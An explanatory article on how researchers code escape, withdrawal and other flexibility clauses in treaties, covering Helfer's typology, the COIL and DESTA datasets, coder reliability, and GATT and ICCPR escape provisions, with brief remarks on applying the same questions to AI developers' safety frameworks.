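# How Escape, Flexibility and Withdrawal Clauses in Treaties Are Coded, and Which Codes Fit AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

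## What are escape, flexibility and withdrawal clauses, and why do researchers code them?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Most treaties contain flexibility clauses, a general name for provisions that let a state lawfully do less than the main text requires. An escape clause lets a state suspend some obligations for a time, under stated conditions, while it remains a party. A withdrawal clause, which lawyers also call an exit or denunciation clause, lets a state end its membership. Other flexibility clauses let a state seek a change in the rules.

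These clauses usually appear at the end of a treaty, among the "final clauses". The legal scholar Laurence Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that researchers long ignored them or dismissed them as boilerplate. Over roughly the past quarter-century, political scientists and lawyers have begun to code them. Coding means asking the same questions of many texts (does this treaty have a withdrawal clause? how much notice must a state give?) and recording the answers so they can be compared.

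### One promise and the ways to loosen it

Article 15 of the *American Convention on Human Rights*, a treaty of the Organization of American States, recognises a right to assemble peacefully and without arms. A government that wants to loosen this obligation has several lawful ways to do so.

Article 15 contains an exception, which is a standing limit on an obligation. A state may restrict assemblies if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for national security, public safety, public order, health, morals or the rights of others. A government that stays within those limits does not have to suspend the obligation, notify anyone or set an end date. Krzysztof Pelc's *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016), a study of trade law, distinguishes exceptions from escape provisions by duration. Escape provisions are meant for shocks whose effects should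 be temporary, while the exceptions in Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, are not temporary. States have used each of the temporary escape provisions far more often than Article XX.

A state can also narrow its obligations when it joins by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies a provision for that state. Article 75 permits reservations within the limits of the general law of treaties.

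A state that is already a party can also suspend some obligations in an emergency, which lawyers call a derogation. Article 27 allows this during a "war, public danger, or other emergency" that threatens the state's independence or security. The suspension may go only as far and last only as long as the situation strictly requires, and it may not discriminate on grounds such as race or religion. The government must immediately tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended, why, and the date the suspension will end. It may not suspend certain rights, including the rights to life, humane treatment and freedom from slavery. It may suspend the right of assembly, so a government facing an insurrection may temporarily ban marches.

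A government that also objects to the rule outside emergencies can propose an amendment under Article 76. Once two-thirds of the parties ratify the amendment, it takes effect among the states that ratify it, and a party that never ratifies remains bound by the old text.

The state can also withdraw from the Convention. Article 78 barred withdrawal for the first five years after the Convention entered into force (the waiting period), and it requires one year between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect (the notice period). A state that withdraws is no longer bound by its promise on assembly or anything else in the Convention, but it remains answerable for violations it committed before the withdrawal took effect.

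Governments weigh these routes against one another. In August 2026, Peru's justice minister, Ernesto Álvarez, said the cabinet had not discussed leaving the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and would instead promote a "deep reform" of the regional system (Correo, *Gobierno no ha discutido salida del Perú de la Corte IDH*, 2026).

Some treaties also provide for waivers, which differ from ordinary escape clauses in that the other parties or a treaty body decide whether to excuse a state from performing an obligation.

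### Helfer's typology

Helfer classifies these and many other devices by the stage of the treaty's life at which they operate, whether one state can use them alone or the parties must act together, and whether they are formal mechanisms or informal practices. The table gives a selection from Helfer's longer list.

| Stage | Formal, one state alone | Formal, parties together | Informal practices |
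|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Reservations; declarations; limits on the territory covered | Provisional application; phased obligations; a minimum number of ratifications | Statements of future intent; practices based on unratified treaties |
| Treaty in force | Escape; self-judging exclusions | Exceptions; special treatment for developing countries; amendment; delegation to courts or organisations | A state's own reading of vague terms; withholding funds; noncompliance; unwritten side agreements |
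| End of obligations | Withdrawal | Limited duration; formal suspension; termination | Staying away from treaty activities; treaties in force but dead in practice |

A self-judging clause lets the party invoking it decide whether its conditions are met. It gives a state far more discretion than Article 27 of the American Convention does, though both belong in the same cell of the table.

It matters whether a device is used by one state or by all the parties together, because the first kind usually reduces risk only for that state, while the second generally reduces it for every party. Devices can also substitute for one another. A treaty that has a short duration or is easy to leave has less need of detailed escape clauses, so a researcher who counts only those clauses could mistake a loose treaty for a strict one.

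The informal column is the hardest for researchers who work from texts. Helfer's *IL/IR Symposium*, a short online companion to the chapter, describes how judging a treaty by its text can lead to errors in both directions. A treaty with few flexibility clauses may constrain states very little because informal practice has softened it. One with many may still constrain them considerably, because concern for reputation or the power of stronger states deters them from using the clauses.

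Swaine, in *IL/IR Symposium*, a reply to Helfer, finds the categories themselves unsatisfying. Swaine would prefer to call temporary relief "avoidance" rather than "escape", since prisoners who escape from Alcatraz do not plan to go back. The more serious objection concerns the line between unilateral and collective devices. States do not always use unilateral devices with full autonomy, and particular states may capture collective ones. Some escape clauses, for example, require approval before a state may use them. *The Continent of International Law*, Barbara Koremenos's book on treaty design, treats that requirement as a separate point of variation. This seems the right response to Swaine, because the objection is much more damaging to a scheme that gives each clause a single label than to one that records separately who may act, on what conditions and with whose consent.

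### What silence means

Many treaties have no clause on one device or another, and a coder has to decide what the omission means. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) supplies default rules, which generally allow some devices and rule out others when a treaty is silent.

- **Amendment.** The parties may amend a treaty by agreement even if the text contains no amendment clause. Every contracting state must receive notice of the proposal and may take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amended version does not bind a party that declines to join it.
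- **Withdrawal.** Under Article 56, a treaty without a clause on termination or withdrawal is closed to withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state relying on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. Separately, a state may leave at any time if all the other parties consent.
- **Suspension.** Without a clause, suspension needs the consent of all the parties. Some of them may also suspend provisions among themselves, if the treaty does not prohibit it, the others keep their rights and the treaty's purpose survives.
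- **Reservations.** A state may make them unless they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

If a treaty has no clause on these matters, states can therefore still amend it and make reservations, but a state normally cannot withdraw from the treaty or suspend it on its own. Coding "no clause" as zero flexibility would be roughly right for withdrawal and suspension but wrong for amendment and reservations.

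Even for withdrawal, a missing clause does not settle whether a party may leave, because that depends on what the parties intended, which has to be judged from the negotiations and their context. North Korea once tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a worldwide treaty with no withdrawal clause. A coder can record with confidence that the clause is missing, but deciding whether North Korea therefore had to stay requires a legal judgement. A dataset that mixes these two kinds of answer will be hard to check.

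The Vienna Convention also allows release from a treaty on grounds that the treaty itself need not mention. One is a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. Serious breach by another party and impossibility of performance can also justify suspension or termination. Because these rules apply to most treaties, they explain little of how treaties differ.

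The Vienna Convention entered into force in January 1980 and applies only to treaties that states concluded after it came into force for them. Its rules apply to older treaties only where they also express customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states generally do and accept as binding. *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter by Koremenos, cites legal scholarship arguing that the rule on withdrawal from treaties that don't mention withdrawal is customary law. It also reports that the average agreement has a withdrawal clause and no escape clause. If so, a missing withdrawal clause needs more explanation than a missing escape clause.

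### Readier to join, readier to defect

Helfer argues that states write ways to avoid a treaty into it, even when they want it to work, because they do not know before joining how burdensome the obligations will become, whether a court will read them broadly, or what voters at home will want in ten years. A flexibility clause works like an insurance policy against such surprises. Other things being equal, more states will join a treaty that has one, and they will accept greater depth, meaning larger changes from what they would otherwise have done.

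Once the treaty is in force, however, a government under pressure can use the same clause, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Even before that happens, a state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to spend money on its own compliance. But if negotiators make the clause very hard to use, cautious states stay out, or they join and then break the rules openly when compliance becomes more burdensome.

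In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos argues that details such as prior approval and notice periods keep states from using these clauses opportunistically, and she disputes the view that the clauses merely soften a treaty. Coding only whether a clause exists therefore misses much of what negotiators were bargaining over.

Flexibility clauses can also insure a state against the risk that other parties pose. *Design trade offs under power asymmetry* examined 2,090 environmental agreements signed between 1945 and 2018. Many such agreements set up a conference of the parties, a standing body that takes further decisions, and weaker states may fear that a powerful member will dominate it. The data supported the study's hypothesis that flexibility clauses are more likely where an agreement combines such a body with unequal power among its members.

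The insurance argument is plausible but difficult to test. If deep treaties have more escape clauses, the clauses may have made depth possible, or negotiators may have added them as protection after settling on a demanding treaty. Swaine also worries that theories of treaty design tend to imagine a state neutrally weighing participation against the risk of abuse, whereas real governments may mostly ask whether they or their partners will need the way out. Swaine therefore wants more case studies of negotiators at work, and warns against a "complete capitulation to bean counting".

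### The Rational Design project

Much of the coding work takes its questions from a 2001 special issue of the journal *International Organization*. In its opening article, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argued that differences between international institutions, treaties included, are not random. States design institutions to overcome particular cooperation problems, the obstacles that stand between them and a useful agreement. The framework singles out four:

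- an enforcement problem, when parties have an incentive to cheat;
- a distribution problem, when several agreements are possible and the parties prefer different ones, as when Canada and the United States divide a salmon catch;
- the number of actors, and the inequalities among them;
- uncertainty, which may concern how others behave, what they want, or the state of the world, meaning the consequences that actions will have.

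Flexibility is one of five design features that the framework is meant to explain, along with membership, scope, centralisation and control. It comes in two kinds. Adaptive flexibility lets one party depart from the rules without changing them. The standard example is an escape clause that isolates a sudden surge of steel imports from the rest of the trade system. Transformative flexibility lets the parties change the rules themselves, as when commodity agreements expire after five to seven years and must be renegotiated.

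Three conjectures connect flexibility with cooperation problems. First, flexibility should increase with uncertainty about the state of the world, because states that can adjust an agreement later need not forgo it now. Second, it should increase with the severity of the distribution problem. The longer an agreement will last, the more each party stands to lose from a poor share and the harder it bargains, so a shorter or renegotiable agreement lowers the stakes. Third, flexibility should decrease as the number of parties grows, because each renegotiation takes more effort and more states might exploit it. For instance, commodity agreements among about forty countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7 countries. Helfer's chapter misstates this last conjecture as an increase. The original conjecture also makes an exception that matters for coders,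 which is that the number of parties may have little effect on withdrawal clauses.

Eight studies in the same issue applied the framework to cases ranging from prisoner-of-war treaties to aviation. The closing article, *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), counted five studies for the uncertainty conjecture and none against, three for the distribution conjecture and one against, and one supporting the conjecture about numbers. This evidence is encouraging but not strong. The contributors shared the rationalist approach and chose which conjectures to address, and the editors warned against reading too much into cases where a problem and its predicted solution both appear. One study also pointed to the value of rigidity, which the conjectures leave out. Where each side's benefit depends on the other carrying out the exact terms of an exchange, both may want binding rules with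 little flexibility.

An argument in the closing article shows how coding can settle points that case studies of a few well-chosen treaties cannot. The editors had invited the theorist Alexander Wendt to criticise the project. He suggested that in fields such as human rights, states prefer rigid rules because of a sense of what is appropriate, and observed that no human rights treaty exempts mass murder. Koremenos and colleagues replied with figures from a random sample of 149 international agreements: 24 percent of the human rights agreements had escape clauses, against 5.4 percent of the economic ones. But these figures don't refute all of Wendt's suggestion. The American Convention has an escape clause but also lists rights that no emergency can suspend, and a researcher who coded only for the presence of a clause would miss that list. Koremenos later built a larger dataset, the Continent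 of International Law, to try to capture such detail.

The same questions arise for AI developers' safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The company writes its framework alone, so the framework falls outside the 2001 definition of an institution as something that actors negotiate with each other, and the Vienna Convention supplies no rules for what the framework leaves out. But the company, too, makes promises about a future it cannot foresee, and anyone relying on them needs to know which ones it can suspend, rewrite or abandon, on what grounds and with how much warning.

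## How is a treaty text turned into data?

Koremenos's dataset, the Continent of International Law (COIL), covers several fields of treaty-making. The fullest account of how the coders worked is Koremenos's 2009 working paper *The Continent of International Law*, which has the same title as the later book.

### Drawing the sample

Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them in the United Nations Treaty Series. States have a good reason to register, because they cannot invoke an unregistered agreement before any UN organ. By 2009 the online series held more than 50,000 agreements.

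Koremenos drew a random sample from this collection because much of the conventional wisdom about treaties rested on a few famous ones. *The COIL sample* (2016), a chapter of the book, describes two resulting conclusions that Koremenos considers false. Scholars who treat the World Trade Organization (WTO) as the typical economic agreement tend to conclude that all economic cooperation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating no matter what the other does. Those who concentrate on a few large human rights conventions tend to conclude that the dilemma never arises in human rights.

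The UN files its agreements under about 300 subject terms, and Koremenos used eight of them to define four issue areas. Economics combines "Monetary matters", "Investment", "Finance" and "Agricultural commodities". Security combines "Security" and "Disarmament". Environment and human rights have one term each. For each area, Koremenos printed the full list of agreements, shuffled it with a random number generator, and checked which agreements qualified.

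This procedure affects how far the results generalise. Any percentage for the whole sample depends on how many agreements come from each area, and economic agreements make up 44 percent of the final sample. Trade is not one of the eight headings, although the standard example of an escape clause comes from trade. The sample also contains only agreements that entered into force, so it excludes any negotiations that collapsed because the parties could not agree on an escape clause.

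### What counts as an agreement

Koremenos kept every agreement drawn from the series unless one of five rules excluded it:

1. **Agreements about negotiations.** Koremenos dropped texts whose main purpose is to arrange the negotiation of other agreements or to name the host of a conference.
2. **Agreements without at least two states.** An agreement between one state and an international organisation is out. An agreement that two or more states negotiated inside an organisation stays in.
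3. **Agreements too unspecific to judge.** The text must require, forbid or authorise behaviour that someone could observe in principle. It must therefore contain, at least potentially, objective criteria for deciding whether a party has performed.
4. **Agreements that only implement another agreement.** A text stays in if it also extends the earlier agreement, or if it gives content to one too vague to qualify by itself.
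5. **Extensions in time.** Koremenos counts an agreement once however often the parties prolong it, but treats a renegotiated agreement as a new one.

Koremenos took the rules on specificity and implementation from United States regulations that define which international agreements the government must disclose to Congress.

The two-state rule and the specificity rule matter most for AI developers' safety frameworks. The two-state rule removed more texts than any other rule, mainly agreements between one state and an international organisation. A safety framework would fail this test because the company that writes it has no treaty partner who could insist on terms such as a year's notice.

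The specificity rule has had much less effect on treaties. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, reported that it excluded few agreements, if any. The threshold is low enough that the Genocide Convention of 1948 passes, even though the coders gave it the lowest of four grades for precision. They called it "very vague" because its definition of the crime leaves open which groups it protects, and it does not settle whether states must intervene militarily to prevent genocide. A 1982 tax treaty between Italy and Australia, which devotes whole articles to definitions, received the highest grade. COIL therefore measures vagueness among the agreements it includes, and excludes a text only when nobody could tell from it whether a party had complied. That almost never happens with registered treaties, but it could easily happen with a document that a company publishes voluntarily.

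### Five hundred questions

Coders answer more than 500 questions, grouped into ten sections, about each agreement. The earlier sections cover basic facts, the substance of the agreement, membership, compliance, the bodies it creates, information exchange and budgets. Most of the questions about flexibility are in the tenth section, which covers reviews, duration, extension, renegotiation, amendment, escape clauses, withdrawal clauses, termination, reservations and declarations. But a researcher who used only that section would miss some devices in Helfer's typology. For example, questions about transition periods, which give states time before an obligation applies in full, are in the compliance section.

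A glossary defines the key terms in the questions and answers, with examples. Coders can open it from within the questionnaire, which helps because many of them work on the project for two years and encounter very different kinds of agreement. Koremenos also wrote it because researchers constantly used terms such as "compliance" and "delegation", but many such terms had never been carefully defined. Critics who disagree with Koremenos's definitions can see what they are and say how their own differ.

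Coders answer all the questions for one agreement before starting the next, so they have the rest of the treaty fresh in mind when they interpret an ambiguous provision. But a coder may apply a slightly different standard to later treaties than to earlier ones. Before using particular variables in certain tests, Koremenos had a third coder check them across the whole sample. The third coder for precision, for instance, looked only at that variable and could spot treaties that earlier coders had graded inconsistently.

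Researchers code treaty design from the text alone. Koremenos argues that trying to establish what negotiators "really meant" would be endless and always controversial. It would also be impossible for most agreements in a random sample, because no adequate record exists.

This makes the coding manageable, but it leaves out whatever states settled informally. Koremenos's 2012 paper gives the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains no punishment provisions even though its parties have strong incentives to cheat. To find similar cases, Koremenos built a statistical model to predict whether an agreement should contain formal punishments. The predictors were the agreement's cooperation problems, its issue area and whether it was bilateral. The model classified 84.6 percent of the agreements correctly. Fourteen agreements had no punishment provisions although their predicted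 probability of having some was at least 50 percent. They included the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Koremenos treats the fourteen as candidates for an informal understanding about punishment. This is a sensible way to decide which treaties need a closer look, though the model may be wrong about any of them.

### Why different people code the clauses and the problems

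COIL exists to test whether cooperation problems explain treaty design, so it needs data on both. Data on the problems are much harder to collect, because a treaty rarely contains a statement of the problem it is meant to solve. Coders have to use background research to answer the question "How can the cooperation problem be characterized?", and they may choose more than one answer.

For a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius, the coders found uncertainty about the state of the world. They cited the economist James Meade's 1961 prediction that Mauritius faced economic and political disaster. In a crisis, its government might want to nationalise foreign companies. The coders also found an enforcement problem, because each state could gain in the short run by seizing investments or blocking transfers, and a commitment problem, because Mauritius wanted to bind its future governments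 so that foreigners would invest. For a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Sound, the strait between the two countries, coders recorded uncertainty about behaviour, because nobody can adequately observe wastewater discharges with the naked eye.

These are judgements, and reading the treaty's final clauses first might change them. A coder who noticed an escape clause could easily infer that the parties were uncertain about the future, and the data would then support the conjecture linking uncertainty to flexibility whether or not it was true. Koremenos therefore assigned the two jobs to separate sets of coders. Those who identified the cooperation problems were to consider only the agreement's substantive goals and ignore its procedural clauses.

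The separation reduces the danger of circular reasoning but doesn't remove it. According to the 2009 working paper, Koremenos and students trained in rationalist approaches to cooperation coded the cooperation problems. They knew what the theory predicted and had the agreement in front of them.

For the 2016 book, coders graded the problems as high or low. *Coding rules* (2016), an appendix to the book, explains that an enforcement problem counts as high if at least some states would do better by defecting while another state cooperates than if both cooperated. Arms control usually qualifies, since a state that limits a weapon while its rival cheats is worse off. Women's right to vote does not qualify, because if one state abolishes it, the other has no reason to follow. A treaty graded low may still have an enforcement problem that falls short of the threshold.

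### What a 4 percent disagreement rate means

Coders train for nine months, including two semester-long courses with Koremenos. At least two of them then code each agreement independently. In 2009 Koremenos reported that coders disagreed on an average of about 15 questions per agreement, or 4 percent of the quantitative questions. The rate for individual agreements ranged from 2 to 15 percent. Koremenos resolved the disagreements in consultation with the coders.

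This is good evidence that the answers do not depend much on which trained coder reads the treaty. It is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because the coders all learned from the same person and used the same glossary, and so could make the same mistake and still agree.

The average also mixes easy questions with hard ones. Coders rarely disagree about whether a treaty has an annex, but they have to judge how precise it is. The working paper gives no separate rate for the questions on flexibility or for the coding of cooperation problems, and either could be well above 4 percent.

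A low disagreement rate is also weaker evidence of reliable coding when a clause is rare. Suppose that 2 percent of treaties contain a clause, and that two coders each tick "yes" at random for 2 percent of the treaties without reading them. They would disagree on about 4 percent of the treaties (2 × 0.02 × 0.98), so a 4 percent disagreement rate on that question would be no better than chance. For a clause that appears in 19 percent of treaties, random ticking at the same frequency would produce disagreement on about 31 percent, so a 4 percent rate would be much better than chance. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the coders' actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The working paper reports only the uncorrected rate.

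Finally, coders may agree perfectly in applying a rule that other researchers would reject. Double coding does not show how much a result depends on such a rule. In the 2012 paper, Koremenos counted a treaty as having formal punishments if it gives states a right to complain to the UN Security Council. Koremenos then tested whether the treaties that unexpectedly lacked punishments had more diverse members, measured by how differently those states voted in the UN General Assembly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference from other treaties was 0.086, which was not statistically significant. When Koremenos stopped counting this right as a punishment, the difference rose to 0.20 and became significant.

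### How many treaties have each clause

COIL's figures come from samples of different sizes. In the 2009 working paper, Koremenos had coded the cooperation problems of 145 agreements and the design of 142. That sample was drawn when the UN's online treaty series ran only to December 1986. The UN later extended the series to February 2005, and Koremenos enlarged the sample to 234 agreements: 103 on economics, 43 on the environment, 41 on human rights and 47 on security. The 4 percent disagreement rate comes from the smaller sample, while the 2016 book uses the larger one.

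In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) reports that 19 percent of agreements in the larger sample have an escape clause and 70 percent have a withdrawal clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have neither clause and no limit on their duration. *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that 96 percent of the sample has some kind of flexibility, presumably because it also counts other devices.

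States thus write a right to withdraw into treaties far more often than a right to suspend. Many treaties therefore give a government in temporary difficulty a written way to end its obligation but not to pause it. The percentages reflect only whether a clause exists, although Koremenos also coded details such as the length of notice periods.

How well outsiders can check the coding depends on what Koremenos publishes. One version of Koremenos's *Data Files* page offers the full coding instrument, the glossary and selected written justifications for the coding of cooperation problems. Another version lists only a data file and a codebook for each of chapters 3 to 10 of the book. Those files let other researchers rerun the book's analyses, but a critic would need the glossary and the justifications to challenge a particular coding decision.

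### Trade agreements

The Design of Trade Agreements database (DESTA) is meant to list every agreement that could liberalise trade, and its coders ask narrower questions than a general dataset could. Baccini, Dür and colleagues first presented the project in *The design of preferential trade agreements* (2011). By then they had identified 690 trade agreements from 1945 to 2009 and coded the 404 for which they had texts. The current version is 2.3, from September 2025, according to DESTA's *Downloads* page (2025).

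Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2020) built the list of agreements in *The Design of Trade Agreements (DESTA) Codebook* from those that governments had notified to the WTO and a second list held by the World Trade Institute in Bern. They then searched regional and World Bank databases and the websites of government ministries. They left out interim agreements, agreements with very small island states and nearly all framework agreements, which set goals for later negotiation. A "framework agreement" in trade usually has too little specific content to code, and shouldn't be confused with an AI developer's safety framework.

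The codebook has a section headed "Safeguard / Escape Clause". A safeguard is a temporary restriction that a country may impose when imports threaten serious injury to a domestic industry, and "PTA" stands for preferential trade agreement. These are some of the questions and the rules for answering them:

| Question | Rule for the coder |
|---|---|
| "Does the agreement contain specific safeguard provisions for PTA parties?" | Yes or no |
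| "Does the agreement outrule the use of safeguards?" | Yes, if the text explicitly bans safeguard measures or all quantitative restrictions |
| "Do parties allow safeguard measures only during a transition period?" | Yes or no |
| Do the parties set a maximum duration different from the WTO's? | Yes, only if the text gives a number that differs from the WTO's total of eight years |
| "Does the agreement mention balance of payment (BOP)?" | Yes, if it does; the provision is often in the chapter on safeguards |

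A treaty that bans safeguards and a treaty that never mentions them both get a "no" on the first question but different answers on the second. Other parts of the codebook are less precise about what a treaty leaves out. When coders record whether a treaty's services chapter guarantees each partner the best terms given to any other country, they enter zero if the chapter lacks this guarantee or if the treaty has no services chapter.

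The rule on duration makes coding more consistent but loses some of the treaty's meaning. A treaty may allow a safeguard only for as long as is "strictly necessary", which is a real limit that a court or panel could apply, but the coder answers "no" because it contains no number. The balance-of-payments question has the opposite problem, because a bare mention is enough for a "yes" even if it gives the parties no right to suspend anything. Baccini and colleagues add up answers like these to produce flexibility scores.

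DESTA records changes to treaties after signature in more detail than COIL does. It has separate entries for accessions, withdrawals and amendments. An amendment's entry covers only what the amendment contains, but some treaties also have a consolidated entry that combines the original with the amendment. The consolidated entry codes a provision as present if either text contains it. This works for amendments that add provisions, but if an amendment deleted a safeguard clause, the consolidated entry would apparently still show the clause as present. That would be a serious flaw in a dataset of documents that are often shortened or rewritten.

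The entries for withdrawals, such as Portugal's from the European Free Trade Association, record that a state left. The 2020 codebook has no question about whether the treaty contained a withdrawal clause or what the clause required. COIL records withdrawal clauses in detail, but its coding of texts does not show whether anyone used them.

Baccini and colleagues also compared DESTA with Piermartini and Budetta's database on technical barriers to trade, which covers sixty of the same agreements. The two databases matched in 88 percent of cases on whether an agreement refers to the WTO's rules on such barriers. They differed on roughly seven agreements, even though the question seems to need little more than a search of the text. Baccini and colleagues rechecked those agreements and found that their original coding was largely right. The comparison covers a single variable, but it is a harder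 test than COIL's because the two teams did not share a trainer or a glossary. COIL's 4 percent might well be higher if people outside the project repeated the coding.

### Environmental agreements

Research on environmental treaties has no single instrument like COIL's or DESTA's. Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features* lists work by many teams, each with its own questions and set of international environmental agreements (IEAs). Bernauer and colleagues coded monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement in 211 agreements. Mitchell and colleagues coded duration and reservations in 517, and Bélanger and Morin coded amendment procedures in 847. The largest coding of flexibility covers the 2,090 agreements in the study of unequal power described earlier. Its six items include exceptions, a notice period under twelve months and partial withdrawal.

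Mitchell and colleagues recorded that 72 of the 517 agreements are expressly indefinite, 55 extend automatically, 28 have a limited duration, and 362 do not mention duration. This coding is more informative than a yes-or-no question about whether each agreement has an end date. That question would have grouped the 72 agreements whose drafters chose an indefinite duration with the 362 whose drafters wrote nothing about it.

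Results from so many separate projects are hard to combine. In Mitchell and colleagues' data, 16 percent of environmental agreements have a limited duration or extend themselves automatically. In COIL, just over half of environmental agreements have a finite duration. Figures on enforcement also vary. Bernauer and colleagues found enforcement provisions in 31 percent of their agreements, while a later team that looked for "specific enforcement mechanisms" in 266 agreements found them in 13 percent. COIL's coders found punishment provisions in 9 percent of its 43 environmental agreements. Some of these gaps must come from which treaties each team included, and others from what each team asked. The published percentages do not show how much each factor contributes. Finding out would require coding the same treaties under each team's rules.

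## What do coders record about an escape clause?

About one treaty in five in COIL has an escape clause, but two treaties coded "yes" may give governments very different amounts of freedom. To capture the difference, a coder has to record each clause's features separately. Three clauses show what those features are.

- **Safeguards.** Article XIX of the GATT lets a country restrict imports that seriously injure its own producers. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which has applied since the WTO began in 1995, adds detailed rules, and members may use Article XIX only in accordance with them.
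- **Emergencies.** Article 4 of the UN's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) lets a state derogate from some rights during a public emergency.
- **Security.** Article XXI of the GATT protects a country's freedom to act for its essential security. Its heading is "Security Exceptions", and whether it belongs with escape clauses at all is a question for the coder.

| Feature | Safeguards (GATT Article XIX and the Agreement on Safeguards) | Emergencies (Covenant, Article 4) | Security (GATT Article XXI(b)) |
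|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Rising imports, after unforeseen developments, that cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers | A public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, with an official proclamation | Nuclear materials; arms and military supplies; war or another international emergency |
| Who decides that it has occurred | National authorities, after an investigation; a WTO panel can review the decision | The state; the UN Human Rights Committee can examine the decision | The state at first; a WTO panel can decide afresh |
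| Approval by others | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Obligations beyond suspension | None listed, but small developing-country suppliers are exempt | All or part of seven articles, including those on life, torture, slavery and religion | None |
| Notification | On opening an investigation, finding injury and deciding to act | Immediately, to all parties, and again when the derogation ends | None |
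| Reasons | A published report on the facts and the law | In the notice to the other parties | None |
| Time limit | Four years, extendable to eight (ten for developing countries) | No fixed date; only what the emergency strictly requires | No fixed date; emergency measures must coincide with the emergency |
| Review | By the state at mid-term, if the measure lasts over three years; by a WTO committee or panel | By the Human Rights Committee | Only if another member brings a dispute |
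| Price | Compensation or equivalent retaliation, sometimes after three years' delay | None | None |

The answers depend on how much text the coder reads. Article XIX by itself does not require an investigation or set a number of years, and limits use of the clause only to "such time as may be necessary". Article 4 does not mention review, which happens through the reports that states submit under another article of the Covenant. A project therefore needs a rule about what counts as part of the clause. A sensible rule would include every provision that a state must follow to use the clause lawfully, wherever it appears.

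### The trigger, and who judges it

How strict a trigger is depends only partly on its wording. In 1951 a group of GATT members examined a complaint by Czechoslovakia that the United States had wrongly used Article XIX to withdraw a tariff concession on women's fur felt hats. The WTO's guide *Article XIX: Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products* reports that all the group's members except the United States agreed that an unforeseen development was one that negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee when they granted the concession. A change in hat fashions did not qualify, but the extent of its effect on competition did.

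The figures on serious injury were inconclusive. The group thought the question involved "a considerable subjective element" and gave the United States the benefit of any reasonable doubt, so Czechoslovakia's complaint failed. A coder should therefore record who makes the first decision, who can overrule it, and how much benefit of the doubt the first decision-maker gets.

The Agreement on Safeguards has since kept the term "serious injury" but restricted how it can be applied. National authorities must consider listed factors such as sales, production, profits, employment and the market share of imports. They must not blame imports for harm that has other causes, and a threat of injury must be "clearly imminent". A dataset that recorded only the trigger's wording would miss these restrictions.

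Article 4 of the Covenant requires an official proclamation, which is easy to check, and a threat to "the life of the nation", which is not. The UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation*, a set of standards for interpreting the Covenant, narrow the second condition. The danger must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory, and it must threaten something fundamental, such as people's physical safety or the state's independence. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, added in *General Comment 29* (2001) that even an armed conflict justifies derogation only if it threatens the life of the nation.

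### Self-judging clauses

A self-judging clause lets the party invoking it decide whether its conditions are met. The leading example is GATT Article XXI(b), which covers any action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall under one of three headings: nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, or "war or other emergency in international relations". Governments have long disagreed about how much the word "considers" lets the member decide for itself.

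In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled on whether it could review a state's use of an escape clause. Russia had required road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan to enter through Belarus, and had banned the transit of some goods unless it authorised an exception. It invoked the emergency heading of Article XXI and argued that the panel therefore could not review these measures. The United States, a third party in the case, argued that the dispute was "non-justiciable", meaning that a panel could make no findings on it.

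In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel identified three possible readings of the clause. "Considers" might apply:

- only to whether the action is necessary;
- also to what the member's essential security interests are;
- also to whether one of the three headings applies, for instance whether there is an emergency.

The panel rejected the last and widest reading, though it accepted that the grammar allowed it. The three headings are there to limit a member's discretion, and they would limit nothing if the member could declare that one of them applied. The panel also thought that outsiders can establish whether an emergency exists. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes are not enough by themselves.

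The drafting history supported the same conclusion. The American delegation proposed the wording in 1947 after an internal argument about whether each country should be its own judge. Those who feared abuse won a vote, so each country could judge only whether its own action was necessary. An American delegate later told the other negotiators that too broad an exception "would permit anything under the sun".

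Members still have a good deal of discretion over their security interests and the measures they choose. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a commentary published on the day of the ruling, sets out the panel's tests. A member must act in good faith and describe its interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more specific the description must be. The measures must also at least plausibly protect those interests. The panel found that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that Russia had met every requirement, so Russia won the case even though the panel rejected its argument about who decides.

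The commentary also applied these tests to the tariffs the United States imposed under Section 232, a national security provision of its trade law. It suggested that American military operations abroad might well count as an emergency, but that the United States would struggle to connect the tariffs to them. If so, the emergency test may be fairly easy to pass, but the plausibility test places some limit on what a state can justify.

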